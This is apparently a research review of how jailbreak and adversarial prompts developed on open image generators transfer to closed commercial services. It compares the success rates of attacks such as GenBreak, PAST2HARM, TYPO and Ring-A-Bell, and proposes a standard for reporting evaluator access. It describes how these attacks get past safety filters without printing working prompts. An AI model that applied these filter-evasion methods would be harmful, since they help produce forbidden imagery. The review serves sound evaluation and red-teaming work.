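Any disturbance lowers the score a little, so random noise is the right baseline. The attacks from Stable Diffusion lowered Instruct-pix2pix's score by only 0.08 to 0.68 points more than noise did, while an attack made on Instruct-pix2pix itself lowered it by 2.33 points more. The Instruct-pix2pix attack did no better than noise on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 0.16 points better on version 1.5. The paper attributes this to the different architecture, which is plausible, but the test doesn't vary architecture on its own.

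Attacks built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 worked well on version 2.1, but attacks built on version 2.1 hardly worked on the earlier two. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* interprets this as version 2.1 inheriting the earlier versions' defects and adding new ones. But version 2.1 may just be easier to disturb, since even the attack built on Instruct-pix2pix lowered version 2.1's score by 1.25 points more than noise did.

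The same study's attacks on the stage that compresses the input picture are a better sign of a shared part. It made little difference which version of Stable Diffusion the attacker used. On each of the four targets, the three attacks gave scores within 0.05 points of each other, as one would expect if the models compress pictures in the same or nearly the same way. But although the attacks transferred almost perfectly, they did little more damage than noise, except on version 2.1.

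*Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that fill in part of a picture. Perturbations made on Stable Diffusion models transferred better than those made on Kandinsky 2.2. The paper notes that Kandinsky combines modules from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, which could explain why attacks on Stable Diffusion carry over to it. This comparison is also between whole models, so other differences could be responsible.

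### Changing one part at a time

Researchers can isolate the text encoder's effect by replacing only that part of the generator. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with an encoder retrained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity. With the new encoder, the success rate of an attack called UD on that model fell from 100% to 12.68%. The researchers then moved the encoder into three related generators without retraining them, and the success rate fell from 95.74% to 22.70% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 83.10% to 23.24% on Protogen, and from 90.14% to 43.97% on DreamShaper.

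The encoder evidently has a large effect on whether the attack works, because only the encoder changed within each pair of tests. The other parts matter too, since the same encoder gave much less protection in DreamShaper than in the model where it was trained.

*Robustness in Both Domains* puts encoders hardened against small text changes into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. Its attack uses only the encoders and changes a few characters in a prompt to push its encoding away from the original. For Stable Diffusion XL, the attack works on the average over both encoders. Stable Diffusion XL's images matched the original captions better with the hardened encoders, even when the attack could change only one character.

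These replacements show that an encoder can carry a weakness or a defence from one generator to another. They don't measure how much an attacker gains from having the target's encoder instead of a similar one. Measuring that would require preparing prompts on two encoders and testing both sets on targets that use each encoder.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, though not on image generators. They altered pictures using only public CLIP image encoders, then tested the altered pictures on more than 20 models that build on CLIP for tasks such as outlining objects and writing captions. Under the threat model, the attacker couldn't query the targets or read their weights, but the proxy and target could share public parts.

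The experiments used two proxy encoders with different architectures, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L. The table shows the results for two models that divide a picture into labelled regions. Each score measures how well a model's regions match the correct ones, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Pictures | CAT-Seg, with a ViT-B encoder | FC-CLIP, with a ConvNeXt-L encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57 | 57 |
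| Altered using ViT-B/16 | 7 | 25 |
| Altered using ConvNeXt-L | 25 | 1 |

Each proxy did more damage to the target with the matching encoder. This is good evidence that a match helps, because a proxy that was simply better would have done more damage to both targets, and a target that was simply weaker would have had the lower score against both proxies. The mismatched attacks still cut both scores by more than half.

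A matching encoder didn't always help. ZSSeg and ZegFormer also have ViT-B encoders, but the ConvNeXt-L proxy did slightly more damage to both. Hu and colleagues suggest that CLIP encoders share weaknesses because of how they were trained. In another test, they replaced the CLIP encoder with one that had the same architecture but was trained only to classify images. Attacks made on that encoder transferred much less well, so similar training seems to matter a great deal even when the architectures match.

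A shared encoder is also only part of the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which studies vision-language models, finds that different image encoders concentrate on different regions of the same picture, and that a full model may rely on different regions from the ones its encoder highlights. A disturbance can therefore fail even when the attacker has the target's encoder, if the rest of the model doesn't rely on the regions the attacker changed.

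If text encoders behave like the image encoders that Hu and colleagues tested, an attacker with a close relative of the target's CLIP encoder may have much of the advantage of one with an exact copy. Classifying attackers by whether they have the exact encoder would then separate attackers with similar chances of success. An exact copy should help most if the attacker has to finish the prompt before sending anything to the target. SneakyPrompt and BEAP suggest that it adds little once the attacker can see the target's pictures and try again.

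## How well transferred attacks work on closed image services

An evaluator of a commercial service needs to know whether a prompt developed on a public proxy also works on a generator that only its owner can inspect. Fewer published results answer this than the word "transfer" suggests, because researchers use it for several kinds of experiment, including some with no public proxy. In *TY=>0*, for example, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took prompts from TYPO, their attack on one commercial service, and tried them on three others.

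| Source of the prompt | Target | What the attacker can't inspect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | Open model | Nothing, except by choice | AutoPrompt, between protected versions of Stable Diffusion |
| Open model | Commercial service running public weights | Filters, prompt rewriting, changes to the model | *GenBreak* on hosted FLUX.1 |
| Open model | Commercial service with an undisclosed model | The generator as well | *GenBreak* on Nano Banana Pro |
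| Closed service | Another closed service | Both systems | TYPO |

An evaluator can fully measure how well attacks transfer to closed services only by developing them on an open model and testing them on an undisclosed one. Readers can't always tell from a paper's labels whether it did this. For example, the "online services" in Dang and colleagues' DiffZOO tests were public models.

### Between open models

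Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, tested transfer with harmless objects. Their method, MMP-Attack, searches for four words that make a generator replace one object with another, such as a car with a bird. The search uses only a CLIP model, without running the generator. They ran the search with the CLIP model from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and again with the different one from version 2.1, then tried both sets of words on both generators. An attempt counted as a success if an object detector found the new object and not the old one.

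| CLIP model used in the search | Success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Success on Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From version 1.4 | 81.8% | 50.4% |
| From version 2.1 | 66.8% | 86.4% |
| None (four random words) | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Within each column, the generator stays the same and only the attacker's CLIP model changes, a comparison missing from the experiments that replaced a generator's text encoder. Using the matching CLIP model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on version 1.4 and 36 on version 2.1, but attacks using the non-matching model still did far better than random words. Each attack rate comes from 2,000 pictures but only 20 sets of words, one for each pair of objects, so a few unusual pairs could have shifted the rates.

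*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* tested newer targets. The researchers started with 100 prompts in each of four categories, used them to develop attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and submitted those unchanged to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Each cell in the next table gives two success rates, the first measured by an image classifier and the second by a vision-language model.

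| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (source) | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68% / 75% | 47% / 50% | 51% / 43% |
| Violent | 91% / 93% | 90% / 92% | 93% / 89% |
| Disturbing | 84% / 82% | 80% / 81% | 78% / 76% |
| Illegal | 69% / 72% | 58% / 68% | 52% / 70% |

The paper's text reports transferred success rates above 50% on both measures, but its table shows lower rates for sexual content on both targets. Success rates for violent and disturbing prompts fell by at most six percentage points after transfer. For illegal content, the rate measured by the classifier fell by 11 points on Stable Diffusion 3 and 17 on FLUX, but the rate measured by the language model fell by only four and two.

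The test was easier than one on a commercial service, because the researchers put the same two filters on all three models. One filter checks only the prompt, so a prompt that passed it on the source model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, should also pass it on the targets. The other filter checks the image, and it probably explains why the share of sexual prompts that returned an image fell from 99% on the source to about 80% on the targets.

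The table also leaves out how often the original prompts produced forbidden pictures on the two targets. This matters because the originals came from I2P, whose labels are unreliable. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel I2P and found that 36.3% of the prompts were safe or unrelated to image safety. If a starting prompt asks for nothing forbidden, a harmless picture isn't a failed attack, and a picture counted as a success may be the judge's mistake.

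### From a public proxy to a closed generator

The same metaphor study also tested DALL·E 3 with 40 prompts, ten from each category. The language model classified pictures from the paper's own attack as forbidden for 78% of the prompts. But this attack queried DALL·E 3 about seven times per prompt and used the responses to choose what to send next, so the 78% is the success rate of a query attack. SneakyPrompt, one of the six baselines, also queried the service.

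The evidence about transfer comes from two of the other baselines, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which both develop prompts on a public text encoder. Ring-A-Bell succeeded with 20 of 40 prompts (50%) and MMA-Diffusion with 12 of 40 (30%). With so few prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Ring-A-Bell's prompts transferred to DALL·E 3, a closed generator, but the proxy may not be the reason. The remaining three baselines have a language model write the prompts, without a proxy image generator or queries to the target. They succeeded with 45% to 50% of the prompts, about the same as Ring-A-Bell. As in the tests on open models, the DALL·E 3 results don't include the original prompts, so some of these successes may not be due to any attack.

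*GenBreak* beat PGJ, one of the three language-model baselines in the DALL·E 3 test, by a large margin. This is stronger evidence that a proxy can help, but the FLUX.1 services in that comparison ran public weights.

Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, reports transfer from an open model to two closed ones. The attack, PAST2HARM, uses a language model to reword a request and revise it after each response from the target model. Mukhopadhyay ran Stable Diffusion XL locally and reached Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 through their APIs. The study used 100 harmful requests from existing benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged the results.

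| Source of the prompts | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | – | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 54.3% | – | 52.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.0% | 54.8% | – |
| Direct attack on the target, up to 8 tries | 69% | 56% | 88% |

If these figures are right, prompts developed on a public model work more than half the time on two current-generation closed services. Mukhopadhyay concludes that an evaluator could test a closed system by attacking a more accessible one and trying the resulting prompts on the closed one.

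But the transfer rates are suspiciously uniform. All six fall between 52.7% and 56.0%, even though the direct attack succeeded far more often on Stable Diffusion XL than on GPT-Image-2. Stable Diffusion XL was the easiest model to attack directly but had the two lowest transfer rates. With one picture for each of 100 requests, every rate should be a whole percentage, but five of the six are not. Mukhopadhyay doesn't give the number of prompts behind each figure or the number of attempts per prompt. If the test included only prompts that had already worked on Stable Diffusion XL, the 54.8% on GPT-Image-2 would be about 48% of the original requests.

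Other figures in the paper conflict too. The success rate for direct attacks on Stable Diffusion XL is 100% in the abstract, 65.9% in the main results and 88% in the appendix. The paper reports about 3,200 images in total, but two parts of the study would need 3,600. A separate analysis that follows 100 prompts through ten turns on three models would take 3,000, and six transfer tests with 100 prompts each would take another 600.

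Even if the table's figures are accurate, they don't show how much the proxy contributed. On Nano Banana Pro, the first rewording succeeded 34.2% of the time, before the attack had received any feedback. Developing prompts on Stable Diffusion XL first would have added about 22 percentage points. Using GPT-Image-2 as the source did almost as well, which makes sense because PAST2HARM uses only a model's responses, not Stable Diffusion XL's public weights.

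Mukhopadhyay also claims to be the first to study how jailbreaks of image generators transfer. This is wrong, since *GenBreak* reported transfer to commercial services in June 2025 and the metaphor study reported transfer to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX in December 2025. The 2024 table by Yang and colleagues is even earlier, though it covers harmless objects. PAST2HARM may be the first to test transfer in both directions between an open model and closed services.

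### From one closed service to another

Xie and colleagues studied prompts that make image generators produce pictures containing harmful instructions as readable text. They excluded the Stable Diffusion family because it can't render text reliably, which would also make it a poor proxy for these attacks. They developed prompts on each of four commercial services and submitted them unchanged to the other three. GPT-5 scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how severe and usable the harmful content was, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. In a manual review, people agreed with more than 95% of GPT-5's judgments.

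| Source of the prompts | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Lite | Qwen-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | – | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66% | – | 74% | 81% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 57% | 72% | – | 78% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 68% | 76% | 83% | – |
| None (unaltered request) | 0% | 12% | 29% | 10% |
| The target itself | 95% | 96% | 91% | 93% |

The rates are all whole numbers, which would fit 100 requests per cell. If so, each has a margin of error of up to ten points, and most of the differences between sources could be due to chance. Seedream has the highest single transfer rate, 83%, but it also returned the harmful content for 29% of unaltered requests. GPT-Image-2 refused or defused every unaltered request, so all its transfer successes depended on the attack.

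Transferred prompts may succeed on GPT-Image-2 because TYPO's general method works there, with refining them on another service adding almost nothing. When Xie and colleagues switched off the search that improves TYPO's prompts through repeated trials on an image service, the prompts still succeeded on GPT-Image-2 62% of the time. Prompts developed on the three other services averaged 64%. A developer who saw only the transfer table might miss this and conclude that weaknesses found in a competitor's product carry over to its own. Xie and colleagues ran the test without the search on only one of the four targets, so the others might differ.

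A closed service is also an odd choice of proxy because it lacks the main advantages of a local model. Attacking GPT-Image-2 directly took an average of 2.61 queries per request and cost less than four cents. For an attacker who can open an account, this is cheaper than developing prompts elsewhere first, and it works far more often. Transfer between services is more useful to developers, who can test their own products with prompts that worked on others.

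### How the service affects the result

Prompt rewriting is the most obvious obstacle to a transferred prompt. The attacker chooses *x*\* for its effect on the proxy, but the target's generator receives *R*(*x*\*), where *R* is the language model that rewrites the prompt. Rewriting should most weaken attacks that depend on an exact combination of words. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, four added words together turned a car into a bird, but none did so alone. If a rewriter kept each word with 80% probability, independently of the others, it would keep all four only 41% of the time.

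Yang and colleagues also tried MMP-Attack's words on DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT. They report that ChatGPT's rewriting of the prompts made transfer harder. They show two successful examples but no success rate, so the test doesn't measure how much harder it was. Ring-A-Bell's prompts are close to gibberish, but the attack still succeeded with half of the 40 prompts in the metaphor study's test on DALL·E 3. Rewriting evidently doesn't stop every attack of this kind. It might even help some, if the language model turns a garbled prompt into a clear description of what it was meant to show.

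An evaluator could use Google's Imagen to measure the effect of prompt rewriting, because customers can switch rewriting off. The evaluator would send the same transferred prompts with rewriting on and then off, keeping everything else the same. None of these transfer studies targeted Imagen.

The text encoder is harder to investigate. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, doesn't describe one. In Yang and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the wrong CLIP model as the proxy lowered the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 50.4%. An evaluator who got 50% on a closed service couldn't tell whether a better-matched proxy would have done much better.

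Filters also differ widely between companies. Jin and colleagues tested general-purpose moderation tools on a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. Google's tool flagged 76% of the harmful prompts, OpenAI's 44% and Microsoft's 32%. Google's also flagged almost 10% of the harmless ones, while the other two flagged less than 1%. The companies may use different filters in their image services, but these differences show how much a transfer rate could depend on the filter alone.

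Researchers sometimes guess which safeguards a closed service uses. Mukhopadhyay lists a "constitutional classifier", a filter that checks outputs against written principles, among the safeguards of both GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, but cites a general work on the technique rather than documents from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes a safety reasoning model and a separate language model that compares requests with the company's policy. These could work like a constitutional classifier, but the card covers a later version than the one Mukhopadhyay tested.

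Results also depend on the random noise from which generation starts. In the metaphor study, the same prompt produced nudity with some starting noise but not with others, on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. Evaluators usually can't fix the starting noise on a closed service, so a single refusal or harmless picture could mean either that the prompt doesn't transfer or that the attempt was unlucky.

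Companies can also change a service between tests. Mukhopadhyay identifies GPT-Image-2 as ChatGPT Images 2.0, and OpenAI has since released versions 2.5 and 2.6. The two 2026 studies cite different Google announcements for Nano Banana Pro, one about Gemini 3 Pro Image and the other about Gemini 3.5. The studies may therefore have tested different systems, and a difference between their results could reflect an update as well as the attack, the requests or the judge.

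Researchers who report a weakness to the company may cause such a change themselves. Mukhopadhyay notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, and had not confirmed any fixes by the time of writing. If the companies did make fixes, the published rates describe earlier versions of their services. Repeating the same prompts after an update would show whether the weakness remained, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

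### If only successes are published

Two successful pictures, like those Yang and colleagues show for DALL·E 3, prove that transfer can happen but give almost no evidence of how often it does. If only 5% of attempts worked, an evaluator who made 40 attempts would have a 60% chance of getting at least two successes to show.

Publishing only the more successful attacks can mislead readers even when every team reports its rate honestly. Suppose many teams each try 40 prompts on a service where the true success rate is 30%, and a team publishes only if at least 16 prompts work. About one team in nine would publish, and the average published rate would be about 43%. A reader who averaged the papers would overestimate the success rate by almost half, and adding more papers selected in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

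There is no register of failed transfer tests, so nobody can say how much published successes overstate how well attacks transfer in general. Most of the low rates that are published are for rival methods used as baselines, such as MMA-Diffusion's 30% on DALL·E 3 and PGJ's 8% on hosted FLUX.1. These rates help to balance the record, but they may understate how well the older attacks transfer. Researchers usually know their own attack better and have more reason to tune it, and they may be using a baseline for a task it wasn't designed for.

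## How evaluators should report access

Evaluators can describe their own tests fully enough for readers to judge them, even though they can't make other teams publish failed transfer tests. The term "black-box" describes access poorly because researchers have used it for GenBreak, which sends each finished prompt to a service once, for BEAP, which may look at 100 pictures from the target, and for DiffZOO's tests on models that anyone can download. Someone who reads only "black-box attack, 70% success" can't tell whether a customer with an ordinary account could do the same.

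A list of assumptions describes an attacker's access more precisely than a label can, even a better-defined one. The rival definitions depend on three facts: whether the attacker had the target's weights, whether the attacker knew or held any of the target's parts, and whether the attacker saw the images that the target's filters blocked. Even if each is recorded only as yes or no, there are eight combinations, too many for three labels to distinguish. Readers who prefer one of the definitions can still work out the label from the list.

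### The four axes of Suya and colleagues

Suya and colleagues made such a list for attacks on image classifiers, sorting 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023 by what each attacker could do and already had rather than by method.

Two of their axes describe the attacker's interaction with the target. One is whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input. The other is how much a query returns: only the predicted label, the confidence scores of the few likeliest labels, or the scores of every label. The other two axes describe the attacker's initial data. Quality is how far this data overlaps with the kind of data used to train the target (not at all, partly or completely). Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

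Feedback matters only if the attacker can query, so the axes reduce to four kinds of contact and six kinds of data, which make a grid of 24 cells. Twelve cells are empty, and eight of those are for attackers with plenty of data that doesn't fully match the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation.

Suya and colleagues treat pretrained models as a sub-axis. Someone who downloads a trained model may have no data, but still benefits from the data it was trained on. They therefore record the quantity of data as zero and set its quality by how well the downloaded model's training data matches the target's.

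This works reasonably well for classifiers, but not for image generators. A CLIP encoder that an attacker downloads may also be a component of the target. The grid puts an attacker who has that exact encoder in the same cell as one who has a different encoder trained on the same data, although Dang and colleagues would call only the second a black-box attacker. The grid also has no place for refusals, because a classifier always returns a label.

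### Equal access for the baselines

Sorting attacks by access also helps researchers choose fair baselines. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses local models to guide its queries to the target. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF reported an improvement over Square Attack, a random search that uses no local models. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four local models in the simplest way they could. They attacked the local models first, tried the resulting images on the target, and ran Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer.

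| Attack | Local models | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Not used | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Used | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Used | 100% | 117 |

With equal access, the older attack needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did. If the images that reached the second stage took about as many queries as usual, they made up only about 5% of the total, and the local models were enough for the rest. Suya and colleagues conclude that equal access can often overturn such claims, but they describe this experiment as preliminary, and it covers only one published claim, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

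Feedback can matter just as much. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack that receives only the target's label succeeds about 20% of the time, while attacks that receive every score almost always succeed. A reader who didn't know about this difference in feedback might attribute the gap to a cleverer method. But more feedback doesn't guarantee a better attack. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use the score of the top label, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used no scores.

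The comparison between DiffZOO and Ring-A-Bell has a similar problem, because DiffZOO had feedback and more tries. A fair test of DiffZOO's search would give Ring-A-Bell the same number of tries and the same judge to pick the best result.

Researchers should also equalise the computing time each attack spends on the proxy. Papers on transfer between classifiers often give every attack the same number of search steps, but some attacks take much longer per step than others. In one test by Suya and colleagues, the success rate of an attack called MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, which still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, or giving all attacks the same computing time.

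It's also hard to know how long to run an attack on the local models. In the same tests, the attacks soon fooled the local models every time, while their success on the target kept rising. Stopping at the first local success would therefore underestimate transfer. But choosing the best stopping point by checking results on the target requires querying it, so the test would no longer be a plain transfer attack.

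### An access statement for image generators

The axes need some changes to fit a generator with filters, random starting noise and parts that may be public. An access statement for such a test should give:

1. The target's name and version, the dates of the test, and settings such as prompt rewriting.
2. Any weights or parts of the target that were public at the time. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, and for a closed service often the only honest one.
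3. The proxy, and the parts it shares with the target. This includes any language model or classifier used in the search, because a classifier that guides the attacker may also be the target's filter.
4. What the evaluator used from the proxy (its gradients, encoded prompts, finished pictures or blocked pictures), how long the search ran and what ended it.
5. The number of requests sent to the target before the final attempt, including any made while tuning the method on other prompts.
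6. What a refusal revealed, from a bare error message to the blocked picture, and whether the evaluator used it.
7. The source of the prompts, the rule for choosing them, and how many the evaluator dropped and at what stage.
8. The number of attempts per prompt, the test for success, and the judge, with a note if the search used the same judge.

The table completes this statement for three sets of tests that their authors presented as tests of online or commercial services. An attack can have several access statements, because the same method may be used against different targets with different feedback.

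| | Ring-A-Bell | DiffZOO | GenBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Gen-2 and hosted Stable Diffusion XL, September 2023 | Public models labelled "stability.ai" and "DALL-E 2" | FLUX.1 [dev] on Leonardo.Ai, FLUX.1 [schnell] on fal.ai, and Stable Image Core, by June 2025 |
| Public weights or parts | Stable Diffusion XL's weights | All weights | Weights of both FLUX.1 models |
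| Proxy and its relation to the target | CLIP text encoder; related to Stable Diffusion XL's, relation to the others unclear | No proxy generator; a language model and image classifiers, separate from the target | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 Medium; made by a different company from FLUX.1 |
| Access to the proxy | Encoded prompts | Full use of the local tools | All pictures, including blocked ones, and filter decisions; about 60 hours per training run |
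| Queries before the final attempt | Yes, to adapt prompts after refusals | Many; total not reported | None used to improve the prompts |
| What refusals revealed | That the prompt needed more changes | Little or nothing; the evaluators chose these models to avoid refusals | No picture, and the attack made no use of the refusal |
| Prompt selection | From prompts already made for other models; no rule given | 20 per concept | 100 per category, drawn at random from those used on the open models |
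| Attempts and judge | No success rate; number of prompts not stated | Up to 48 finished prompts in the main tests; automatic classifiers, one of which may also guide the search | One attempt per prompt; classifiers also used in training |

Researchers have called all three attacks black-box, but their columns differ in almost every row. Only GenBreak's column gives clear counts and shows no feedback from the target.

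A company that limits suspicious accounts to a few requests should worry more about GenBreak than about DiffZOO, since GenBreak does its searching elsewhere.

An evaluator can write most of the statement before the test, including the number of prompts and attempts. This makes it harder to stop early after a good run or to drop awkward prompts afterwards. For a harmless test of a service that blocks pictures of rain, a complete statement could be this short:

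> We tested version 3 of the service from 5 to 9 October, with prompt rewriting on. The company publishes no weights and does not name its text encoder. We prepared prompts on a local copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using its text encoder and the pictures it produced, and stopped each search after two hours. We don't know which parts the two systems share. We sent the service nothing before the final attempts. Refusals came with a reason code, which we recorded but did not use. We drew 200 prompts at random from a public list of captions and dropped none. We submitted each altered prompt and each original in three separate requests. Two people who had not seen the prompts judged whether each returned picture showed rain.

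### How many prompts are enough

Dang and colleagues' 55% for DiffZOO on "stability.ai" means 11 successes in 20. Wang and colleagues' 70% for GenBreak on Leonardo.Ai means 70 in 100. The 20 prompts leave far more room for chance, and a confidence interval shows how much. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of prompts, it runs between

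[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 11 successes in 20, the interval is about 34% to 74%. For 70 in 100, it is about 60% to 78%.

DiffZOO-Lite, the version without gradient estimates, succeeded 14 times out of 20 on the same target. The confidence interval for its success rate is about 48% to 85%, which overlaps heavily with DiffZOO's. An evaluator needs about 380 prompts to estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points.

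The interval is also useful when every attempt fails. No successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%, and no successes in 100 with a rate as high as nearly 4%. A company that tries 20 transferred prompts and gets 20 refusals therefore has weak evidence that its filters work.

These figures treat the attempts as independent, but pictures from the same prompt usually aren't. Each of MMP-Attack's success rates, for example, came from 20 sets of words with 100 pictures per set. If results within a set had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 pictures would carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. An evaluator with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new prompts than from more pictures from the same prompts.

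The interval also accounts only for random variation, not for a biased choice of prompts, errors by the judge or an update to the service during the test.

### Retries

Suppose an attack works 30% of the time on the first try, and an evaluator allows three tries per prompt. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the result depends partly on the prompt, extra tries help less. The table gives three cases with the same success rate per try.

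| How the prompts behave | One try | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 30% of the time | 30% | 66% |
| Half the prompts work 60% of the time, the rest never | 30% | 47% |
| 30% of the prompts always work, the rest never | 30% | 30% |

Real services probably fall between the first and last rows. New starting noise changes the picture on each try, but a filter that checks only the customer's prompt may return the same result every time. An evaluator therefore has to measure the three-try rate rather than calculate it from the one-try rate. Publishing the result of every try would let readers work out both rates.

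Retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless pictures as forbidden, and its errors are independent. An attack that tries 48 prompts for each request, as DiffZOO can, would then appear to succeed on 62% of requests without producing any forbidden pictures. A second judge that the search hasn't used should check the pictures that the first one accepted.

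A prompt that really worked once may fail when reused. SneakyPrompt's success rate on Stable Diffusion fell to about 69% when its prompts were reused, probably because the search had stopped at the first success and some prompts had worked by chance. Both rates are worth reporting, because the first-use rate applies to an attacker who needs one picture and the reuse rate applies to someone who copies a prompt from elsewhere.

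### Prompt selection and the meaning of success

Two evaluators can get different success rates from the same results if they divide by different numbers of prompts. Suppose an evaluator starts with 200 prompts, finds that 80 work on the proxy and sends only those to the target, where 40 succeed. The transfer rate is 50%, but the attack has worked for only 20% of the original prompts. A researcher studying how similar the two models are would want the first figure, while a company estimating its exposure would want the second, or a new test with all 200 prompts.

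The 40 successes may also include prompts that needed no attack. If 30 of the 80 original prompts already produced the forbidden picture on the target, the attack added between 10 and 40 successes. The evaluator has to run the originals on the target to find out how many. Several of the transfer studies skipped this step.

The definition of success can also change the count. In the formal definition by Jin and colleagues, a prompt succeeds only if it passes the prompt filter, its image passes the image filter, a judge finds the image harmful, and the image matches the original request. The last condition excludes harmful images unrelated to what the attacker asked for.

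This is a sensible standard, but evaluators have to fill in some details. The match between picture and request is a score from 0 to 1, and the formula as printed requires a perfect 1. In practice, an evaluator needs a lower threshold and should state it. The formula also pairs each prompt with one fixed picture, so it doesn't specify how to count a prompt that works only on some tries.

### The definitions in official and audit documents

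Citing NIST's official definition of a black-box attack does not fully describe an evaluator's access, because NIST's white-, grey- and black-box labels cover only what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, separately describes what the attacker can do. It notes that query access to generative systems varies with how much control the user has over the output and how much information comes back with it, which is close to an access statement.

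The labels are also defined inconsistently. Under the general definition, a white-box attacker knows both the model and its training data, and an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data is an example of a grey-box attacker. In the chapter on fooling trained classifiers, white-box access requires only the architecture and parameters. An evaluator with a full copy of Stable Diffusion but not its training images would therefore be grey-box under the general definition and white-box under the chapter's definition. The glossary has no entry for white-box, grey-box or black-box.

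*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses auditors who work with a developer's permission. In its terms, a black-box auditor sends inputs and studies the outputs, a grey-box auditor sees some of the system's inner workings, such as encoded inputs, and a white-box auditor has full access. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its documentation, training data and internal test results.

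The outside-the-box category is useful because it separates what an auditor knows about the target from how they can interact with it. An auditor who learns from the company which text encoder its service uses has black-box access plus outside-the-box information, and can report the two separately.

Neither document discusses a shared text encoder. The next table applies their definitions to four cases.

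| What the evaluator has | Vassilev and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account and no inside knowledge | Black-box | Black-box |
| An ordinary account and the name of the target's text encoder | Black-box or grey-box | Black-box, plus outside-the-box information |
| An ordinary account and a public copy of that encoder | Probably grey-box | Unclear |
| All the target's weights but not its training data | Grey-box or white-box | White-box |

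The third case is unclear. Casper and colleagues list transfer attacks among the techniques that need only queries, which suggests black-box access. But they also list encoded inputs among the internal information that makes access grey-box, and someone with a copy of the encoder can compute those without getting them from the target.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, while Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough. These positions are compatible, because the first only sets a minimum. One reason the first paper gives is that black-box results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. For an image service, this holds only if the auditor's account has the same model version, prompt rewriting and filters as a customer's. A test account that shows blocked pictures may reveal more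 about the generator but less about what customers receive.

Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box auditors can't study the filters separately from the rest of the system, which is the difficulty with GenBreak's 30% result on fal.ai. One of their main conclusions is that to interpret the results, readers need to know what access an auditor had and which methods they used.

### What current reports leave out

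Few evaluators had followed this advice by early 2025. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems for how fully each described its context. Only 7 included any information about the evaluators' access or resources, and none included enough for the top score. None described what changes to the system would make the results out of date, which is a serious gap for services that change several times a year.

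Staufer and colleagues scored 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found that only 2 called for reports to disclose the evaluators' resources and access. One was the EU's AI Act, scored together with a draft of its code of practice, and the other was an international scientific report on AI safety. None of the six company policies called for this disclosure. The scores are coarse and come from the researchers' own reading, but even if a few are wrong, most of the frameworks did not call for it.

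Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a checklist that evaluators can publish separately or inside an existing report. It covers who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were paid, and who reviewed the work. The researchers based it on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts, and found no established standard for reporting this kind of context.

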